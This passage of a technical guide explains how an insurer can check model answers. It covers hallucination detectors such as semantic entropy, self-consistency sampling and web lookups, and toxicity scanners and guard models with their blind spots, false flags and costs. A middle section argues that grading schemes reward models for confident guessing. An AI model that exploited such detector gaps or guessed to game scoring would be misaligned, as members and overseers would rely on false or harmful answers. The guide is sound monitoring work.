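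Yu and colleagues tested only English, so their figures are weak evidence of how accurate the checker will be for members who write in Spanish. The checker may have to compare a Spanish answer with an English plan, and a mistranslated term such as "deductible" can change the meaning of every other claim in the answer. The insurer should measure accuracy on Spanish answers separately, with bilingual staff labelling them, before it lets the scanner approve them.

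## Checking claims when there is no source document

When the assistant adds that an MRI doesn't use X-rays, a groundedness check can show only that the plan doesn't mention it. The insurer's marketing tool has this problem with almost every answer, because employees ask it general questions and the model answers from what it learned in training. A hallucination here means a false statement. To catch one, the wrapper can look up the claims on the web, or it can look for signs that the model is unreliable on the question by asking it several times and comparing the answers, or by checking the model's own confidence.

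### Asking the same question several times

Suppose an employee asks the marketing tool when the insurer's state began requiring health plans to cover annual mammograms. If the same question is put to the model several times, it should give the same year every time if it learned the date well, but will often give different years if it is guessing.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) built a detector on this idea. It generates several more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the original. If the tool's answer gives the year as 1989, and only five of nine further answers give the same year, that sentence gets a poor score. The method needs no database, no access to the model's internals and few samples. With ChatGPT making the comparisons, the correlation with human ratings was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20. A successor, *FactSelfCheck* (2025), scores single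 facts instead of whole sentences, which makes it easier to correct one wrong date without changing the rest.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a related method in Nature that measures how widely the answers vary in meaning:

1. Ask the question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go together if each implies the other, which an entailment model can judge. "1989" and "The rule took effect in 1989" are one group.
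3. Work out each group's share of the answers, p.
4. Combine the shares into one number, the semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ p ln p

Here are ten invented answers to the mammogram question:

| Answer | Samples | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1991 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| The state has no such rule | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed, so 0.90 suggests real uncertainty. Entropy doesn't show which answer is right, and the six that agree may be wrong.

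Without the grouping step, ten different ways of writing "1989" would look like ten different answers. But grouping can also separate answers that are compatible. "March 1989" implies "1989", but the reverse isn't true, so a strict program would put them in separate groups and raise the entropy needlessly. The method also makes little sense for requests with many good answers, such as slogans for a dental plan, because the answers will differ without any of them being false.

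### How well disagreement predicts errors

Researchers usually score these detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a worse score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

*BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with other signals, including whether the answer changes when someone rewords the question. It scored 0.81, compared with about 0.58 for semantic entropy alone and 0.57 for SelfCheckGPT on the same questions. A cheaper version that uses five API calls scored 0.78.

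BEACON scored lower on individual test sets than its overall 0.81. It scored 0.75 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and 0.71 on PopQA, which asks about facts of varying obscurity. Part of the overall score may therefore come from recognising which kinds of question models tend to get wrong. On yes-or-no questions it scored only 0.54. With only two possible answers, a model that is wrong has fewer ways to disagree with itself. This matters to an insurer because "Is this covered?" is a yes-or-no question.

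Much of this research also uses small models. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its test models may not behave like larger ones such as Claude.

### Errors that the model repeats every time

If the state changed the starting age for mammogram coverage after the model's training ended, the model may still give the old age ten times out of ten. The answer is then wrong, even though its entropy is 0, the best possible score.

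Farquhar and colleagues claim only that semantic entropy detects "confabulations", their term for arbitrary errors that change from one attempt to the next. Discussions of the method sometimes overlook this limit. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate and treats an answer as more trustworthy when the samples agree. Such answers are more trustworthy on average, but the gate would let through every mistake that the model had learned well enough to repeat in each sample.

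This weakness may matter more as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer errors that vary between samples, while the number of errors repeated across samples stayed the same or rose. Repeated sampling therefore misses a growing share of the remaining errors. All four types of detector in the study had trouble detecting these repeated errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which combines disagreement between answers with the probabilities of individual words, also reports that consistently confident hallucinations remain hard to identify.

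Small samples are more likely to miss inconsistency in a model's answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, five samples will all give that answer 77% of the time.

A second model can help, because different models often repeat different errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* improved detection by using a second model's internal activations. API customers can't do that with hosted models, but they can ask another company's model the same question and compare the answers. This takes one extra call and would catch some repeated errors, but not those that both models picked up from the same outdated web pages.

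### Looking the claims up

A web search can catch an error that the model keeps repeating, because the evidence comes from outside the model. The checking program splits the answer into claims, searches for each one and has a language model judge whether the results support it.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE, an established tool, checks claims without a source document. For each claim, SAFE runs five Google searches, basing each query on the earlier results, and then judges the claim. But it reads only the short search snippets, so it may reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table halfway down a page, or accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous.

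Fan and colleagues built a checker that opens the pages:

1. A model extracts each claim along with the source that the answer cites for it.
2. A planner searches for evidence, up to five times, and stops when it has enough.
3. The program downloads the most promising web pages and PDFs and selects up to about 1,500 words from them.
4. A judge decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If the judge can't decide, another model with web search takes over.

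The two decisions in step 4 catch different errors. In one example, a model cited a paper about a test called SimpleQA and wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time.

The team compared three checkers with two human annotators on more than 120 claims from ten answers:

| Comparison | Agreed that the source exists | Agreed on whether it supports the claim |
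|---|---|---|
| One human with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's checker with the humans | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Opening the pages seems to help, but the test covered only ten answers on research topics. The human labelers needed about ten hours to label them.

A judge that uses search will probably approve a mistake if it finds the same one on five websites. The queries also go to a search company, so the wrapper shouldn't build them from a member's question about her health.

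For some claims, a simple lookup is enough. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models recommend software packages that don't exist. Invented names made up 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages the models mentioned, and the best model did no better than GPT-4 Turbo had in an earlier study. Ordinary code can look up each name in the package index. It should also flag very new packages, because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent.

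### What the model's own confidence can add

The wrapper can prompt the model to add a percentage confidence to its answer. This uses a few extra tokens and works with any provider. As with a scanner's score, the insurer has to test whether the percentage is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the answers marked "90%" are correct. If an outdated rule is firmly embedded in the model's training, the model will probably give a high percentage for it, so this method shares the main weakness of repeated sampling.

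Token probabilities are a more direct measure, and some APIs return them as logarithms, or "logprobs". If the model gave the token "1989" a probability of 0.6, the token's logprob is ln 0.6, or −0.51. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a simple detector that averages the logprobs over the whole answer and treats a low average as a warning. The average can also be low because the model divided probability among several ways of phrasing the same fact.

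Most of the newest hosted models don't return logprobs:

| Models | Can a customer get token probabilities? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort set to `none` |
| Claude, through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible layer | No |
| Gemini 3.x | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, but only for customers who already used the 2.5 models |

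The OpenAI rows are based on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells customers to remove the logprobs setting whenever the model reasons before answering. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that the compatibility layer ignores the setting. The layer returns no error, so a wrapper that expects a confidence score may get an empty field.

Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) promoted them as a way to build more reliable applications. About a year later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why they had stopped working (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The reply was that 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Gemini 4 came out after that exchange, so a customer should send it a test request to see whether it returns logprobs.

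These changes can break a working detector. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer says they had to drop logprobs after moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini and asks what else could provide a confidence score.

Providers have also restricted the settings that control randomness. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom `temperature`, which controls how varied the answers are, and Google (2026) deprecated its version in July. Customers can still repeat a question at the default setting, but they can't increase the variety of the answers. Anthropic's compatible layer returns exactly one answer per request, so collecting ten samples takes ten calls.

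### Detectors that need access to the model's internals

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, for example to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy without generating extra answers, which would avoid most of the computation that repeated sampling requires. But API customers don't receive the activations, so the insurer could use a probe only if the provider ran it and returned the score.

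As a workaround, the insurer can pass the answer through an open-weight model and read that model's internals on its own machines. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from that of the model that wrote it. For example, a small open model might assign a low probability to a date that is correct but obscure.

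### How often current models are wrong

The answer depends heavily on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks models difficult factual questions in business, health, law and other fields. Its net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones and doesn't penalise "I don't know". The published figures for Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader, and for its predecessor imply this breakdown:

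| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, older questions | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0 in November 2025. The improvement is real because version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy.

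The site's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all the answers that weren't fully correct, so it is easy to misread. Fable 5.2's rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%, even though the model got only 12% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has one of the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%, presumably because it declines most questions. A builder should therefore compare the share of all questions that each model gets wrong, and how many it answers.

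HalluHard asks models to cite their sources in 950 conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, often on obscure points. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of the time without web search and about 30% with it. A claim counts as a hallucination if either its citation or its content fails, so these rates include true statements with invented sources. Opus 4.5 is also about a year old. Even so, the result suggests that a model's answers still need checking when it has a search tool.

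Hallucinations also became more common later in a conversation, as the models built on their earlier mistakes. Rates are far lower on easier material, and Fan and colleagues cite about 1% for the GPT-5 family on questions about well-documented topics. A general question about how MRI scans work is closer to this easier material, while a question about one state's insurance rules is closer to HalluHard.

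### Do training and grading reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination has two causes. The first is statistical. A model learns from text to produce plausible sentences, and if it can't tell true statements from false ones, it will sometimes produce false ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already shown that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate at some minimum rate, even under ideal conditions.

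The second cause is grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points more on average than "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing popular tests are scored, because adding a few more hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

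The arithmetic shows how much a penalty matters. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model is correct with probability p, guessing pays only when

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses one point, as in AA-Omniscience, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Raising that threshold to 90% requires a penalty of nine points. The insurer might well want the higher threshold for questions about coverage, where a false promise can cost a member thousands of dollars.

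The argument explains guesses better than it explains other errors. A model that repeats an outdated rule isn't guessing, and rewarding it for admitting doubt won't help if it has none. A lack of knowledge also doesn't explain why models with web search misstate sources they have just found. Recent progress may also come more from added knowledge than from added caution. Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the share of wrong answers fell by half, while the share of partial answers and refusals stayed at 9%. The two models were tested on slightly different questions, so this comparison is rough.

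Refusing more often isn't enough either. In the study of invented software packages, GPT-5.4-mini refused almost a third of the requests but still had the highest rate of invented names when it did answer. The point about incentives seems right, though, and an organisation can act on it without waiting for the public tests to change. The insurer, for example, can avoid choosing its model by accuracy alone, which would favour a model that guesses.

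### What each check costs

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At 1,500 tokens in and 300 out, each answer costs 0.6 cents, or $600 a day for the insurer's 100,000 answers. The table shows what each option would add, leaving out the cost of any hidden reasoning:

| Option | Added cost per day | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
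| Ask for a confidence percentage (10 tokens) | $10 | Almost none |
| Supply 1,000 tokens of approved text | $200 | One document search |
| Generate five more answers | $3,000 | Little, if they run at the same time |
| Generate ten more answers | $6,000 | The same |
| Check every claim by web search | About $1,100 for the searches, plus the model calls | Perhaps 15 seconds or more |

If one answer takes three seconds, ten more would take 30 seconds in sequence. If the wrapper requests them at the same time as the original, it adds only the wait for the slowest one, plus a moment to group the results. The wrapper has to hold the answer until then, so it can't stream the answer to the member. Generating the extra answers with a cheaper model would save money, but it would measure that model's uncertainty instead of the original model's.

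In HalluHard, the searches for ten answers cost about $0.11, and each answer contained about 12 claims. If every search step takes one model call, a single answer could need 73 calls: one to extract the claims, then up to five searches and a verdict for each claim. Extraction, five searches and a verdict have to run in order, so at two seconds per call, checking one claim would take about 14 seconds, plus any time to download pages.

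For subjects that come up often, supplying a source is a better use of money than repeated sampling. It costs a thirtieth as much as generating ten more answers, and it lets the wrapper run a groundedness check afterwards. As long as someone keeps the text current, it also deals with the outdated mammogram rule, which repeated sampling would miss. For the marketing tool, the compliance team could maintain a page of state coverage rules and have the application include the relevant lines in the prompt.

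For subjects that no approved text covers, the insurer should start by instructing the model to say that it doesn't know, which adds no API calls. Staff can test the instruction by asking about laws and benefits that don't exist, along with ordinary questions that the model should still answer. The member-help assistant can be strict and send members to a phone line, because they are likely to act on what it tells them.

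Repeated sampling is more affordable as an audit. Running ten extra answers on 500 of the marketing tool's replies would cost about $30 at the same prices, and the replies with the highest entropy would show which subjects need a source. Web search suits a finished brochure because a minute's wait is acceptable and the text contains no member's details.

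## Scanning outputs for toxic content

An accurate answer can still be unfit to send. Suppose a member asks whether her plan covers a knee replacement, and the assistant replies, "Yes, as you'd know if you had bothered to read your plan." A groundedness check would pass this answer because the claim about coverage is correct. A toxicity scanner might pass it too, because every such scanner checks for categories that someone chose, and those may not include this kind of rudeness.

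The list in OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free scanning service, has 13 categories:

| Categories | What they cover | How they might come up at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| `harassment`, `harassment/threatening` | Abusive language towards anyone, with or without a threat of serious harm | The assistant insults a member |
| `hate`, `hate/threatening` | Hatred based on traits such as race, religion or disability, with or without a threat | An answer about wheelchairs contains a slur |
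| `self-harm`, `self-harm/intent`, `self-harm/instructions` | Promoting or depicting self-harm, stating an intention to do it, or explaining how | A member in distress writes to the assistant |
| `sexual`, `sexual/minors` | Text meant to arouse, but not sex education; any sexual content involving a child | Answers about contraception should pass |
| `illicit`, `illicit/violent` | Advice on breaking the law, with or without violence or weapons | An answer explains how to use someone else's insurance card |
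| `violence`, `violence/graphic` | Death, violence or injury, with or without graphic detail | An answer describes surgery after a car crash |

These categories don't cover contempt expressed without abusive words, or bad advice given politely, such as "You can safely stop your blood thinner while you wait for approval." An answer with no offensive words that talks a member out of appealing ("Appeals hardly ever succeed, so I wouldn't bother") could cost her thousands of dollars.

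A scanner can do much worse on harms that its list of categories covers only in part. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 23 scanners on model answers. OpenAI's scanner caught 93% of the answers about causing physical harm, but only 32% of those in a group that combined scams, psychological manipulation and misinformation. Advice on running a scam fits OpenAI's `illicit` category, but the list has no category for manipulation or misinformation. A scanner can also flag text that others pass, in areas its developer's policy emphasizes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran Meta's Llama Guard on sentences that four other filters had all passed, and 69% of its "unsafe" verdicts were for intellectual property or privacy, which feature heavily in Meta's usage policy.

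### Three kinds of scanner

| Kind | Example | Who sets the categories | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | OpenAI's omni-moderation | The vendor | A score for each category |
| Guard model | Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard, Llama Guard 4 | Mostly the developer who trained it | A label such as "safe" or "unsafe" |
| Policy reader | gpt-oss-safeguard | The customer, in a written policy | A verdict with its reasoning |

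A fixed classifier takes the least work. The insurer sends text to OpenAI and gets back a score for each category, but it can't add categories and must share the text with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) describes a model from September 2024.

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. The insurer can download an open-weight guard model and run it on its own machines, so members' text stays there. *ExpGuard* (2026) traces the best-known family, Llama Guard, from a first version built on Llama 2 to a third built on Llama 3.1. Llama Guard 4, released since then, has 12 billion parameters. Some guard models also accept an edited category list, so they overlap with policy readers.

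OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The customer writes a policy and sends it with each text. For the rude knee answer, the insurer's policy might read:

> Flag an answer that mocks or blames the member, talks down to her, or discourages her from appealing, such as "As you'd know if you had bothered to read your plan." Do not flag a polite correction, a clinical term such as "morbid obesity", or a plain denial of coverage such as "Your plan doesn't cover this. You can appeal within 180 days."

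OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when rules change often, the subject is nuanced, there are too few examples to train a classifier, and speed matters less than a good explanation. Contempt for patients meets most of these conditions. The model's reasoning also helps a nurse who reviews the flag. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the safety group ROOST, explains how to draft a policy, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies ready-made policies.

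OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test in which the model applied several policies at once and scored a point only if it got all of them right. On this test, gpt-oss-safeguard beat the larger gpt-5-thinking. But TechInformed reports that OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks. The insurer could start with a written policy and train a small classifier once its nurses have labelled enough answers.

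### How they compare on clear-cut cases

Waibl and colleagues used 1,000 harmful answers and 300 harmless ones, and ran most of the scanners five times. The costs below scale their figures up to the insurer's daily volume:

| Scanner | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Time per answer | Cost per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict mode | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $9 |
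| GPT-5.2, asked whether the text is harmful | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $95 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s | $24 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.52 s | $10 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 s | $10 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 s | Free |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 s | $3 |

The best guard model did as well as a general model at about a tenth of the cost and delay. OpenAI's score was low partly because the test included harms that its category list leaves out.

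The false-positive column looks better than it is. A model that flagged none of the 300 harmless answers could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. At the insurer, that would mean 1,300 false flags a day against about ten toxic answers. The researchers also deliberately left out borderline text. *Exstill* (2026), in a comparison that included its developers' own guard models, found that gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless items.

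Detection varies just as much between tests. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* combined four older datasets and found that Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed up to 75% of the unsafe content. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did best, at 84%. A high rank on one benchmark is therefore little more than a reason to shortlist a scanner.

An insurer that writes its own toxic test answers should also check their source. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored a suspiciously high 97% on a test that included items written by another Mistral model. The score fell to 94% after those items were reworded.

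### Reading a result from OpenAI

OpenAI's guide prints the result for a frame from a war film. Here is part of it, with the scores rounded:

```json
{
  "model": "omni-moderation-latest",
  "flagged": true,
  "categories": {
    "violence": true, "violence/graphic": false, "harassment": false
  },
  "category_scores": {
    "violence": 0.860, "violence/graphic": 0.377, "harassment": 0.001
  },
  "category_applied_input_types": {
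    "violence": ["image"], "violence/graphic": ["image"], "harassment": []
  }
}
```

The top-level `flagged` is true because OpenAI's model classified the image as potentially harmful, and `categories` shows that the reason was violence. The graphic violence score of 0.377 was too low for that category to be flagged too. The insurer should read the `harassment` entry as "not checked" despite its tiny score, because the list beside it is empty and OpenAI checks harassment only in text. For a text answer, the lists would contain `text`.

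The service also detects some categories better than others. OpenAI's information sheet reports a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Sexual content scores 0.950, but instructions for self-harm score 0.673 and threatening harassment 0.637. OpenAI ran those tests on public data available in September 2024.

An application that uses OpenAI's models can add a `moderation` setting to its normal request and get scores for the prompt and the answer in the same response. For an answer from Claude, the wrapper has to make a separate call. Several details of the service can catch a builder out:

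- **A good refusal can raise a flag.** If a member writes about suicide and the assistant responds with a crisis line, the answer may score high for `self-harm`. A wrapper that replaces every flagged answer with "I can't help with that" would delete the phone number.
- **A failed check returns an error in place of scores.** Code that reads a missing `flagged` field as false will pass the answer. OpenAI's sample code looks at the result type first.
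- **The check skips tool names, descriptions and schemas.** This matters most for an organisation that connects its model to other companies' tools.
- **Scores for a streamed answer arrive only when the answer is complete.** The insurer already holds each answer for the groundedness check, so it loses nothing here.
- **OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model.** A threshold that worked in December may flag twice as much in March. The `model` field in the sample contains only the general name `omni-moderation-latest`, so an audit record that copies it wouldn't reveal the change. The insurer can request the dated version by name, if OpenAI accepts that, and rescore the same 200 stored answers every week to see whether the numbers move.

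### Harmless text that scanners flag

Much of the early research on false flags concerned dialect, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews it. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who had labelled the training data. When the researchers told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers called fewer tweets offensive. The same year, Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

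The problem has persisted since those studies. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model, and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English on average, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate".

Words that name a group cause similar errors. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to commercial services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. In one dataset with 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service labelled 385 of the 400 statements as toxic. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did somewhat better overall, but all five tended to flag reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hatred). The tests ran in 2024, before OpenAI released its current model.

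General models also flag harmless text and miss harmful text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on the same 1,400 or so items, about half of them harmless. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, and both it and a Mistral model flagged a harmless statement in which someone described themselves. OLMo 2 7B instead missed 54% of the harmful items. These are small, older models. The newer GPT-5.4-mini flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones.

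At the insurer, such errors would affect members who mention their identity. A man who says he is gay when he asks about HIV-prevention drugs should get the same service as anyone else, and a good answer may well repeat the word "gay".

Legal language is another source of false flags. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested models on 238 harmless questions in Chinese about law and compliance, such as whether an online post would be a crime under a specific article of law. One model with no special training flagged 85 of them, and another flagged 215. After training on similar questions, the better model flagged one, but its accuracy on a general safety test fell from 60% to 57%. Mixing general examples back into the training reversed that loss.

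Chen tested questions rather than answers, and on a different subject, but medical answers probably have the same weakness because they contain many words that look alarming out of context. For example, "Your plan covers residential treatment for eating disorders" is close to the wording of OpenAI's self-harm category. Before launch, the insurer could scan 500 good answers about overdose treatment, abortion, sexual health and injuries. If the scanner flags 40 of them, there is a serious problem for the members who most need a clear reply, even if the overall false positive rate looks unremarkable.

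### Hidden hatred, and languages other than English

Implicit hate contains no slurs or swear words, but it may suggest that a group is worth less than other people or that disabled people are faking their disabilities. *Lost in Moderation* found that Jigsaw's service missed 75% of the hateful items in a dataset of mostly implicit hate, and Amazon's missed 52%.

Sabadin and colleagues tested newer systems in 11 languages. Native speakers had written or checked all the sentences. For each language there were about 140 examples of implicit hate and several hundred harmless sentences that resembled hate, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The table shows the two strongest systems:

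| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

PolyGuard missed little of the toxic content in English and Spanish, but it also flagged most of the harmless sentences. A larger model helped in nine of the languages but hardly at all in Arabic or Hindi, so an upgrade may widen the gap between the members a scanner serves best and those it serves worst.

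The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, and the developers had built these guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. Two of the three researchers also work for a moderation company. Even so, the smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 78–85% of the difficult harmless sentences in ten of the 11 languages, compared with 0.7% of the harmless answers in BELLS-O. Both figures are for strict mode, which flags text the model labels "controversial" as well as text it labels "unsafe".

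The Spanish figures are mildly reassuring for the insurer because they are close to the English ones. If many members write in Arabic, the insurer shouldn't rely on either scanner before testing it on Arabic answers.

### When people disagree about the label

These percentages are accurate only if the labels are right. Sabadin and colleagues compared each system with individual native speakers, whose balanced accuracy was 0.99 in English but only 0.70 in French, where they judged 55% of the sentences labelled harmless to be hateful. The English figure is inflated because that test includes only sentences on which most people agreed. The scanners scored reliably below the humans in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the low human score was easier to match.

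Labellers' own views also affect what they call toxic. Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

Guard models also disagree with each other. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge scored 0.60, but Llama Guard scored only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Requiring two scanners to agree before blocking an answer would therefore let through much of what either one flags alone.

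The insurer can't remove this uncertainty, but it can record it. Two people should label each test answer separately, at least one of whom speaks the member's language or dialect, and the insurer should keep both labels when they differ. If the nurses disagree about a case, it is a poor candidate for automatic blocking.

### The end of Perspective API

Until recently, many researchers avoided defining toxicity themselves by using Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer that Jigsaw launched in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will run until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw won't help customers move to a replacement. Developers whose wrappers still call it have less than four weeks to replace it.

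*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to evaluate the models. Some developers therefore trained models on text that Perspective had filtered and then graded them with Perspective, so its mistakes could pass through both steps unnoticed.

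Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a full log of changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that rescoring a popular set of test prompts with a later version moved about 10,000 of them from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the text was unchanged. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark.

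Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. The insurer's typical answer runs to about 1,200 characters, so more than half of it would have been left unscored. A builder can test any scanner for such a limit by placing an obvious insult at the end of a long, polite answer.

Hartmann and colleagues think OpenAI's service could create the same dependence, since it too is free, has a fixed list of categories and can change without changing its name. They are also wary of guard models that take their definitions from a prompt, because people rarely keep track of prompt versions. That objection is weaker for the insurer than for a research field, because the insurer only needs to compare its scores with its own earlier ones. It can keep a copy of an open-weight model indefinitely and store each version of its policy beside its Rego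 rules.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Some harm can't be detected from a single message. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which an older sister might write about a surprise present and an adult stranger might write to isolate a child. A scanner that reads only the message must score both the same. Research on grooming also describes long stretches of praise and small talk, which no list of harmful words would catch.

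The insurer's most serious case is self-harm. Suppose a member mentions in her first message that she has lost her job and can't see a way forward. Four turns later, she asks how much of her medication she can collect at once. The assistant answers, "Your plan covers up to 90 days at a time." The answer is true, grounded and polite, and it would pass every scanner described so far.

The simplest improvement is to scan the member's messages as well as the answers, and apply the result to later turns. If her first message scores high for `self-harm/intent`, the wrapper can treat the rest of the conversation as sensitive, including the question about her medication. This works best when people state their intentions openly, since a message like "I can't see a way forward" might score low.

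The question put to the model matters too. Waibl and colleagues included 100 plainly worded self-harm messages in their tests of user input. Qwen3Guard caught 91% and OpenAI's moderation service 87%, but GPT-5.2 caught 67% and Claude Haiku 4.5 just 38%. The researchers had asked these two general models whether each prompt was harmful. A person in distress may not seem "harmful", so the insurer's policy should ask whether the writer may be at risk.

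A scanner can also read several turns together. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* reports that gpt-oss-safeguard can classify entire chats, so a policy could cover signs of distress followed by questions about medication. Scanning whole chats takes more computing. If each turn adds 350 tokens, rescanning the conversation after every one of ten turns means reading 19,250 tokens, compared with 3,500 for scanning each turn once. Reading only the last three turns would take less computing, but it would miss earlier signs of distress, such as a mention of a lost job.

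Nobody can yet say how well such a check would work. BELLS-O used single exchanges, and Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test set that pairs harmful and harmless versions of the same message for grooming, coercion or scams. The insurer and its mental-health clinicians would have to write their own test conversations, including some where a sad member asks an ordinary question about a refill.

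Longer memory also reduces members' privacy. Linking separate conversations might reveal that someone returns each night in a worse state, but the insurer would be building a record of that person's mental health from casual remarks. Limiting checks to one conversation seems reasonable for an assistant that answers coverage questions. The case for checking earlier conversations would be much stronger for a companion app, where people may confide for months.

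## Setting thresholds and acting on a flag

Once the insurer has chosen its scanners, it has to decide how high a score must be for an answer to be flagged, and what the wrapper does with flagged answers. Both decisions depend on how often flags are correct.

### How many flags are right

Precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly bad, depends on the base rate (p), the recall (r) and the false positive rate (f):

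precision = p·r ÷ (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

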